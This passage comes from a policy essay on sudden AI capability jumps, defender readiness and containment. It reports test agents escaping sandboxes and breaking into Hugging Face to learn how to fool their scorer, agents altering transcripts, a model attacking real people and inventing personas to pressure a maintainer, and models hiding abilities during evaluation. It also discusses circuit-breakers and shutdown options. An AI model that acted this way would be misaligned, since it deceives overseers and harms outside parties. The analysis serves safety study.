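| **Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic** | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
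| **A major unsolved problem in mathematics** | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Todd attributes his errors partly to two mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years without leaving its trend, but someone who expected another two points every six months would predict 10%.

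Although some forecasts were too low, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on employment and economic output by now. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new capabilities take time to change the economy. In an earlier review, Epoch AI found that median forecasts of AI's benchmark scores in 2025 were mostly close. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills and probably the most important benchmark for people planning defences. AI scored 20 percentage points higher on it than forecasters expected.

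An unprepared hospital suffers the same harm whether AI capability jumped or forecasters misread a steady trend. Better forecasting can prevent the misreading but may do little about a real jump.

### What people outside the companies can see

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, which can make steady progress look sudden to outsiders. Suppose a company's best model improves by one point every month. If the company waits eight months between releases, the public sees a jump of eight points.

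Outsiders who see only released models may miss a jump in capability. According to Zvi, the acceleration in METR's estimate of AI progress becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. On Epoch's index of released models, the best score rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, close to the existing trend, while Anthropic's internal index jumped.

Withholding models can therefore reduce the warning society gets. Anthropic's pause in general release, for example, prevents independent researchers from testing its new models. Companies can reduce this problem by giving trusted evaluators early access and publishing the evaluators' findings.

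Governments had the same difficulty in 2025. Clymer and colleagues wrote that the American and British testing institutes examined models before public release but could not track models that companies used only for their own research. Both sides of the joint statement in Asterisk fear a secret intelligence explosion partly for this reason.

Giving evaluators access to a company helps outsiders less if the evaluators can't publish their evidence. METR spent more than two months inside Anthropic and could state its overall conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to combine the evidence, so even insiders might disagree about whether a jump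 had begun.

Tests can also miss a jump. If a model already solves almost every task in a test, the test can't show that its successor is ten times better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the upper limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

A model can also recognise that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible. That works when a model has no reason to hold back, but a model might conceal a dangerous ability if it expected the developer to respond by restricting or retraining it. Its score would then understate its ability. If the model later used the ability it had concealed, even its developer could mistake a long-standing skill for a sudden jump.

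Records of ordinary work help show whether a model is hiding its abilities, because a model that pretended to be weak at everything would be useless to the company. But a model could still work well and hide one particular skill, and people can read only a tiny fraction of the records. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitoring flags around 100,000 records a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

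Clymer and colleagues think the automation of research is unlikely to surprise developers, because they can see how much code AI writes and how long its tasks are. That seems right for the share of work AI does, but it is less certain that developers would know what the resulting models can do, especially if the models hide their abilities.

### Which observations should change people's minds

Both sides of the joint statement in Asterisk want measurements that could distinguish their two futures before either arrives. The evidence from 2026 suggests several:

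| What to watch | Should worry people who doubt a jump | Should reassure people who expect one |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended research** | Expert reviewers regularly accept papers by newer agents | Newer agents keep failing for the same reasons, even as their benchmark scores rise |
| **Research ideas** | AI supplies most of the main ideas behind a new model | People still supply them several generations from now |
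| **AI's share of research** | As the share rises, equal gains in capability take less and less time | The share rises, but capability improves no faster |
| **Computing power** | Progress speeds up while the computing power for research stays the same | Progress speeds up only when companies add computing power |

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Nobody can tell how much of the increase came from AI agents without separating their effect from that of the added computing power.

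Outsiders can run only the first of these tests themselves, if they can get access to the newest models. The others need figures that the companies hold. OpenAI argues that AI companies should be required to publish signs of recursive self-improvement, but each company still chooses what to measure and when to report it.

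## Whether defences can be ready before the capability spreads

Warning of a jump helps only if defenders can finish their work before attackers get the capability. Whether they finish in time depends on how quickly competitors catch up, how long any restriction lasts, how large the jump is, and how fast the defenders work.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose a company's new model is worth *J* months of ordinary progress. Defenders can absorb *r* months of progress per month, so they need *J*/*r* months to adapt. Rivals or open-weight models catch up after *L* months, and restrictions add *D* months. Society is then exposed for

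*J*/*r* − (*L* + *D*) months

if the result is positive. Otherwise the defenders finish in time. *L* + *D* is roughly the length of Toner's adaptation buffer. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Situation | *J* | *r* | *L* | *D* | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One company has the capability**, and defenders keep pace with ordinary progress | 18 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 months |
| **Defenders get the new model first** and work twice as fast | 18 | 2 | 8 | 4 | None, with 3 months to spare |
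| **A known capability becomes cheap**, so attackers have it immediately | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 months |

In the first situation, six more months of restriction would end the exposure, and so would making the defenders 50% faster (*r* = 1.5). The defenders' speed matters more for a larger jump, because a given increase in speed saves more time when there is more work to do, while each extra month of restriction still saves one month. If *J* were 36, society would be exposed for 24 months. Six more months of restriction would reduce that to 18 months, while doubling the defenders' speed would reduce it to six.

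This seems to favour resilience, but the two strategies can depend on each other. Defenders may be able to work twice as fast only because a company gives them its model while withholding it from everyone else.

The model treats readiness as all or nothing, although an electricity company may remove much of the danger early by repairing its most important systems first. Exposure also doesn't always lead to harm, because attackers still need a motive and some skill. The model also covers only one fixed level of capability. With *r* = 1, defenders reach that level after 18 months, but by then the best AI models have advanced for another 18 months. The model doesn't apply to an AI takeover, since a system that escapes its developer is dangerous before anyone else catches up.

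### Whether a larger jump gives a longer lead

The lead, *L*, may depend on the size of the jump, *J*. If competitors continue at the ordinary pace, a larger jump gives the leader a longer lead. A rival that was eight months behind before an 18-month jump would need 26 months to catch up, and defenders with *r* = 1 would finish eight months before then, even without any restriction. This is most plausible if the jump came from an enormous amount of computing power or years of unpublished research.

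If the jump came from a simple idea, a larger jump could shorten the lead over rivals. They would learn that something they had thought impossible can be done, and they would have more reason to copy or steal it. In September the NSA (2026), the US electronic intelligence agency, warned jointly with two other American agencies that Chinese companies were using the answers of American models to train their own on an industrial scale. Withholding a model makes this kind of copying harder.

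For misuse, the most important lag is often that of open-weight models, which criminals can run without supervision. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind gives a rough figure for this lag. But the lag varies between tasks. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security company Hacktron gave eight models the same software and tools and measured how many of 15 previously fixed flaws each could rediscover. They concluded that open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones, but the gap was narrow and closing fast.

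Hacktron got a different result when it tested whether models could use a flaw. For *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, it gave five models a working attack on the programming language PHP and asked them to adapt it to an isolated test website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. All three open-weight models failed, including one that had more than 20 hours.

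Hacktron didn't give older closed models the same task, so the result can't be converted into months. The result also comes from a single task, set by a company that works with OpenAI. But the two tests suggest that attackers with open-weight models may be able to find flaws well before they can reliably exploit the hardest ones. A single value of *L* for "cyber capability" would hide this difference.

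### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was an attempt to give defenders time to prepare before the capability spread. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. Its roughly 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a slightly earlier version with an older Claude model.

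Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. There the repairs have been much slower. The May figures come partly from a dashboard that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted at the time, and the November ones from Anthropic (2026):

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
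|---|---|---|
| **Possible flaws found** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| **Reported to the software's maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Patched** | 97 | 629 |
| **Share of reported flaws patched** | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100 flaws. At that rate they would need nearly four years to deal with the reports they already had, even if Anthropic sent no more.

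Some of those reports don't need a patch. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them, but Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without that check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity. A false report can still take hours to rule out, so a model that produces many of them could lower *r*.

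Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is harsher about the project, counting only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The higher number is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

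Garrity adds that attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which he takes as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The number could also be low because flaws were repaired before attackers found them.

Checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses that repaired their own code were much faster, using a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and didn't have to coordinate with outsiders.

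The same AI model can therefore speed up repairs greatly at a large company but barely at a volunteer project. The public figures probably understate what Glasswing's partners achieved, because companies such as Microsoft can repair their own products without appearing in Anthropic's count. But those companies also use open-source software, so they remain exposed to flaws that its maintainers haven't yet fixed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* described Anthropic's plan to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. The November figures suggest that more money and staff would help most with that later work.

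### What happened when the PHP patches came out

A patch protects nobody until someone installs it. PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, showed in October how difficult that can be.

In 2024, an outside audit found the first signs of a memory problem in PHP. According to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the PHP Foundation admits that work on a fix stalled repeatedly, partly because the security team was overstretched and feared releasing a faulty one. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

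The security company Calif began another audit in July 2026. A researcher who used AI then reported that attackers could exploit the problem to run their own code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause on the same day. The foundation made the repair its top priority on 11 August, and the patches came out about ten weeks later, on 21 October.

During those weeks PHP's defenders relied on secrecy, which failed just before the end. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate on the afternoon of 20 October. About five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The first scanning tools named after the flaws appeared roughly eight hours after that, and more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools by the official release. Some of this scanning was defensive.

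Releasing the patch would have ended the secrecy even if nothing had leaked, because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs. *D* therefore gave PHP's programmers time to write the patch but gave most website owners no time to install it. Some Linux distributors and software vendors received the patches early, which helped their customers but made a leak more likely.

Many owners couldn't install the official update. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations ran versions that no longer had active support. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them immediately. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution.

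Large providers responded fastest. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the French hosting company protected more than six million websites on 5,000 servers. Its engineers also wrote fixes for eight old versions that had no official fix. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, blocked known forms of the attack for all its customers, including those who pay nothing. A single flaw could threaten so many websites because they all depended on one language, but many of them also shared a few providers, so a small number of engineers could protect them quickly.

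The damage was smaller than many experts had feared. After three weeks there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. In the worst known case, the security company Dream says attackers took over 25 servers, some of which allegedly belonged to organisations linked to the US government (TechRadar, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, 2026).

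Hacktron's test suggests that the damage was limited partly because attackers had to adapt the method to each target, and open-weight models couldn't do this for them. If those models had been able to do it in three hours, the same slow patching could have led to far more break-ins. The PHP case is therefore reassuring about October 2026, but much less so about the time after open-weight models catch up.

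The October patches were not enough, and everyone who had installed them had to update again. In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that bypassed the October fix, according to Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu*.

### Replacing weak cryptography

The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December are harder to fix than a software bug because they are in the underlying mathematics. Organisations have to replace the affected methods altogether.

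Replacements already exist. Governments and companies had been preparing for quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption, and the US government had adopted post-quantum standards based on different mathematics. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic say their findings don't affect those standards. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* cites Cloudflare's figure that post-quantum encryption already protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network. Years of preparing for quantum computers had reduced society's exposure to a danger few people were expecting, which is the kind of benefit supporters of resilience hope for.

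The companies are trying to lengthen *D* by keeping their methods and exact timeline secret, and to raise *r* by encouraging everyone to switch sooner. These aims conflict slightly. The announcement gives organisations a reason to act, but rivals also learn from it that there is something to find. Because the companies haven't publicly named the affected methods, most organisations can't tell which of their systems to replace first.

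How long an organisation is exposed depends largely on its own timetable. Suppose that others rediscover the weaknesses by December 2027. This date is only an illustration, but the deadlines are real:

| Who | Deadline for switching | Exposure if others catch up in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI and Anthropic** | First half of 2027 | None |
| **US federal agencies**, for certain uses of their most valuable systems | 2030 or 2031 | Three to four years |
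| **Large organisations in Britain** | 2035 | Eight years |

The American deadlines come from a June order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the British one from Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The table assumes each organisation finishes on the last day allowed. Britain's cybersecurity chief has since urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster.

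Some equipment will be slow to replace whatever the deadline. Many devices use cryptography built into their hardware to check that their software is genuine. In MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA warns that this cryptography can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. New encryption can't protect data that someone has already copied, so diplomatic cables and medical records may have been at risk for years.

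The new standards could also have weaknesses. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of them. The research isn't a practical attack, but Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Experts quoted in the article recommend continuing to switch to the new standards, combining several methods, and building systems whose cryptography is easy to replace. Such systems cost more at first, but they would raise *r* for every later discovery.

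### Why the balance differs between software and biology

The offence-defence balance describes how easy it is to attack compared with defending. It can change as both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) argues that growing investment on both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

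Searching for software flaws is one of their examples. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can then expect to have 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws:

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
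| 99% | 1 |

Attackers find the most flaws that defenders have missed when both sides search moderately well. When both search badly, attackers find few flaws, and when both search extremely well, defenders have already repaired nearly all of them. A jump that takes both sides from finding 10% of flaws to finding 50% would therefore be worse than one that takes them to 99%.

This depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. Suppose both sides find 90% of the flaws, but defenders repair only 12% of the ones they find. That is the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by November. Attackers would then have about 80 usable flaws instead of nine. Better AI could make software much safer in the long run, but the slow repairs after Glasswing show how society could get stuck in a dangerous intermediate stage.

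Another advantage of software is that defenders can copy a patch to a million computers at almost no cost, whereas they have to manufacture and deliver every vaccine dose. An attacker may also be able to change a virus so that an existing vaccine no longer works. Biology therefore has no obvious equivalent of a program whose flaws are nearly all repaired, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which more investment favours defenders, may never arrive there.

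AI also speeds up a smaller share of the work in biological defence than in software defence. Suppose a country needs ten months to respond to a new virus: one to design a vaccine, four to test it and five to make and distribute it. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would shorten the response to nine months, so *r* would rise only from 1 to about 1.1. If a software company took nine weeks to find a flaw and one week to repair it, an AI system that found the flaw instantly would raise *r* to 10.

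Toner accepts that defenders could sometimes use the newest models against attackers who have older ones, for example to develop vaccines against engineered viruses. She also suggests antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, better disease monitoring, and controls on who can buy key materials. These measures are especially useful after a jump, because defenders can start preparing before they identify the exact virus.

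The physical obstacles that bioterrorists face could give defenders more time than they would have against a cyberattack. But if a biological attack succeeded, defenders couldn't respond within hours, as Cloudflare did. The case for restriction is therefore stronger in biology than in software. Delaying the spread of a capability by a month is worth more where defenders can't easily work faster, as long as they use the month to build up stockpiles and factories.

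### What measures of readiness can show

To use the exposure model for a decision, a government would have to estimate *r*. Most measures of readiness describe a country's condition at one moment and don't show how quickly it can adapt.

The most relevant proposal comes from Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They sort indicators into three groups, and apply them to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks:

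| Group | What it covers | Cyber example | Chemical and biological example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services | Population health and density |
| **Coping capacity** | Resources for responding immediately after a shock | How quickly and widely users install patches | Stocks of medical supplies |
| **Adaptive capacity** | Policies that reduce risk over the longer term | Training of security specialists | Screening of DNA orders |

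A framework like this can reveal gaps while there is still time to fill them. When Gandhi and colleagues applied it to Australia, they found that the country might benefit from larger stockpiles for health emergencies, screening of purchases of dangerous materials, and better adherence to cybersecurity practices across government. Governments could also have measured the share of PHP installations without active support, a sign of weakness, long before October.

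Judging how much readiness is enough is harder. Gandhi and colleagues found no agreed standard of adequate resilience to compare Australia with, and they didn't calculate an overall score. Many of their sources were rankings, and a country can rank above its neighbours even if all of them are badly prepared. They also found no cybersecurity index with sufficiently detailed data. Some indicators are only rough proxies, such as the number of people in a country who use the programming site GitHub as an estimate of its supply of security professionals.

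High scores can also be misleading. The Global Health Security Index, one of the sources for the Australian assessment, ranked the United States the best-prepared country in the world in 2019. Within three years, Covid-19 had killed about a million Americans. The index measured laboratories, plans and other resources, but these were of limited use without quick decisions and public trust.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives only a snapshot, and suggest adding data over time. Patch installation is a good place to start because it has a clear beginning and end. A government could record how many days its hospitals, water companies and banks took to install the October PHP patches, and compare that with the time they took in November. It could also run unannounced drills in fields where real emergencies are rare, for example to time how long a city takes to distribute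 masks from its stockpile.

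## Whether containment would hold, and what could be done if it failed

While defenders prepare, the developer has to keep its new system confined. A sharp jump threatens confinement before other forms of containment, such as export controls on chips, which work just as well the day after a jump. A test environment may work less well then, because engineers designed it for the model they expected and checked it against the attacks they could think of.

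Developers also run a new model many times, so a small chance of escape adds up. If a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of escaping during each test, the chance that it escapes at least once in 10,000 tests is about 10%. If its successor has a one-in-1,000 chance per test, an escape is almost certain over the same number of tests, even though any single test would still look very safe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

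The July attack that Amodei later cited in his call for a slowdown began as a test of AI agents' hacking skills. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended its agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, similar in scale to one that OpenAI has since released.

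OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers,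 so the attack didn't help them.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One held back until another agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, but this didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents that continued shared everything they found. By cooperating, the group did things that no single agent could have done, so AI capability can jump without a new model. A developer that tests agents one at a time could miss such a jump.

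OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected any of OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents, which by then had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

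OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved the software using what it learned from this attack. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

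The incident therefore shows that confinement can fail without a sharp jump in capability, at least when a developer leaves out safeguards it already has. It is weaker evidence about how well a carefully monitored test would contain a model.

Investigating afterwards was also difficult. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, although only on a small scale. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. If a more capable system falsified its records thoroughly, investigators might never find out what it had done.

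### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

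No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure everything the models could do. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A sudden jump in capability would make this mistake easier, because a sensible decision could become dangerous within months.

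AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling the model its target was a real person unrelated to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Developers therefore can't assume that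 a model able to describe a boundary correctly will respect it.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached outside systems, in their case after accidental connections to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American that the failures differed but shared a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* points to another common factor, the testers' decision to turn off safeguards against hacking. Monitoring tests and keeping those safeguards on would be fairly easy improvements, but they might not contain a much stronger model.

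### Better behaviour in newer models

Some newer models break boundaries much less often. Help Net Security reported in November that, in Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rates the new model's misalignment risk as low, and Zvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic also replayed the attack on the software project from one point in the transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

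But newer models don't always behave better. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The security company Gray Swan measures how often models get around the rules to raise their scores. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, a Bulgarian news report on the results, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Good behaviour by the leading companies' models doesn't help if a dangerous capability arrives in a model from a less careful company.

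Even at a rate of 3.1%, at least one crossing would be very likely over 100 independent scenarios. In July, a discovery by one agent was soon available to hundreds.

Models may also behave better because they recognise the test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that, nobody can say how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to real work.

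Monitoring could make up for some of this uncertainty, but it may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) offers a framework for stopping a system that has escaped containment. It first separates emergencies in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan is useless in the impossible cases, so people can only try to prevent them.

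The best response to a costly but recoverable emergency depends on whether the AI system is working against people. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. For example, thousands of trading agents might drain money from a market in seconds, though none has the goal of causing a crash. Disconnecting them ends the problem. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that people set up beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

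An adversarial system adapts to whatever people do, so it might learn where an automatic cut-off is set and stay below it. Gruetzemacher recommends that officials in these cases start with limited measures, escalate to harsher ones if necessary, and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

He also sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt infrastructure:

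| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **0:** no significant limits on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| **1:** significant limits | Emergency shutdown of AI systems by regulators, division of national networks into separate parts | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
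| **2:** widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutdown of power and production, even at catastrophic cost |

A class of measures is appropriate once an incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would do. Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose power permanently. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for this class because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

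The Hugging Face attack was far too small to count as a loss of control under Gruetzemacher's definition, but it shows how hard it can be to place an incident in one column of this table. It looks accidental because the agents were only trying to pass a test. But they also hid their work and looked for new routes when OpenAI closed old ones, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types can overlap.

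He also leaves out detection and verification, which is a larger gap. OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day of the alert, eight days after the break-in. It has since told staff to pause the relevant activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it eventually aims to make shutdown automatic. Half an hour would have been quick enough in July, when the attack developed over days, but it might be too slow for a system that could copy itself elsewhere in minutes.

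Speed matters most just after an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a highly capable system has become independent but hasn't yet spread or made backups. A sharp jump would probably create this situation, because the system would be new and other systems wouldn't yet depend on it. A prepared team might stop the system by shutting down one data centre, while a team that needed a week to agree on a plan might have to shut down a national network.

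### Making sure the threat is gone

Copies of a system can survive after its activity has been stopped. If officials reconnect the networks while a copy remains, the emergency can start again, and the system may have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate step, threat neutralisation, between containing a system and lifting the restrictions.

In a small example from early July, OpenAI fixed an internal service without understanding that its agents' behaviour was the threat. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the service, the security team closed one route the agents had been using, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. This also happened to erase the agents' message board. On 8 July, the day OpenAI completed the repair, agents found new routes and set up another board.

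After an accident, neutralising the systems may only require removing whatever allowed them to reinforce one another. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting them in a limited safe mode first. An adversarial system is much harder to remove, because it might hide dormant copies or deceive the people who check whether it has gone. The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. He doubts anyone would accept either measure unless the damage had already been close to existential.

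### When the system has spread around the world

OpenAI could end the July incident because it controlled the computers the agents ran on. The company expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon. AISI estimated in the summer that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. Once people can run such agents on their own machines, no single company will be able to switch them all off.

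A 2025 analysis by Vermeer of RAND examined what governments could do about a rogue AI that had spread globally. Gruetzemacher discusses its three main options, and each has severe limits:

- **Shutting down the internet.** Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. A partial one would slow the system, but it could probably continue to spread in places that stayed connected.
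- **Using other AI against it.** One version would hunt down and delete the rogue system, but it would probably need as much freedom to act, so it could become a danger itself. Another would multiply quickly and use up the computing resources the rogue system needs. Vermeer isn't sure it could compete, and nobody has built either version for this purpose.
- **Setting off an electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. It would also cut the power to hospitals, water pumps and food storage, so Gruetzemacher counts it among the Class 2 measures.

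These limits make it much more attractive to prevent a system from spreading. A playbook by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, focuses on what people let an AI system do, because nobody yet understands well how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control.

The playbook sorts incidents by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. By these definitions, the July incidents were deviations. Stix and colleagues want clear categories partly because officials who call every deviation a loss of control could make the public sceptical of warnings about actual ones.

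They then recommend examining three things before anyone puts a system to work:

- **Deployment context:** where people will use the system and for what. A fault in a system that runs a power grid could spread to hospitals and banks.
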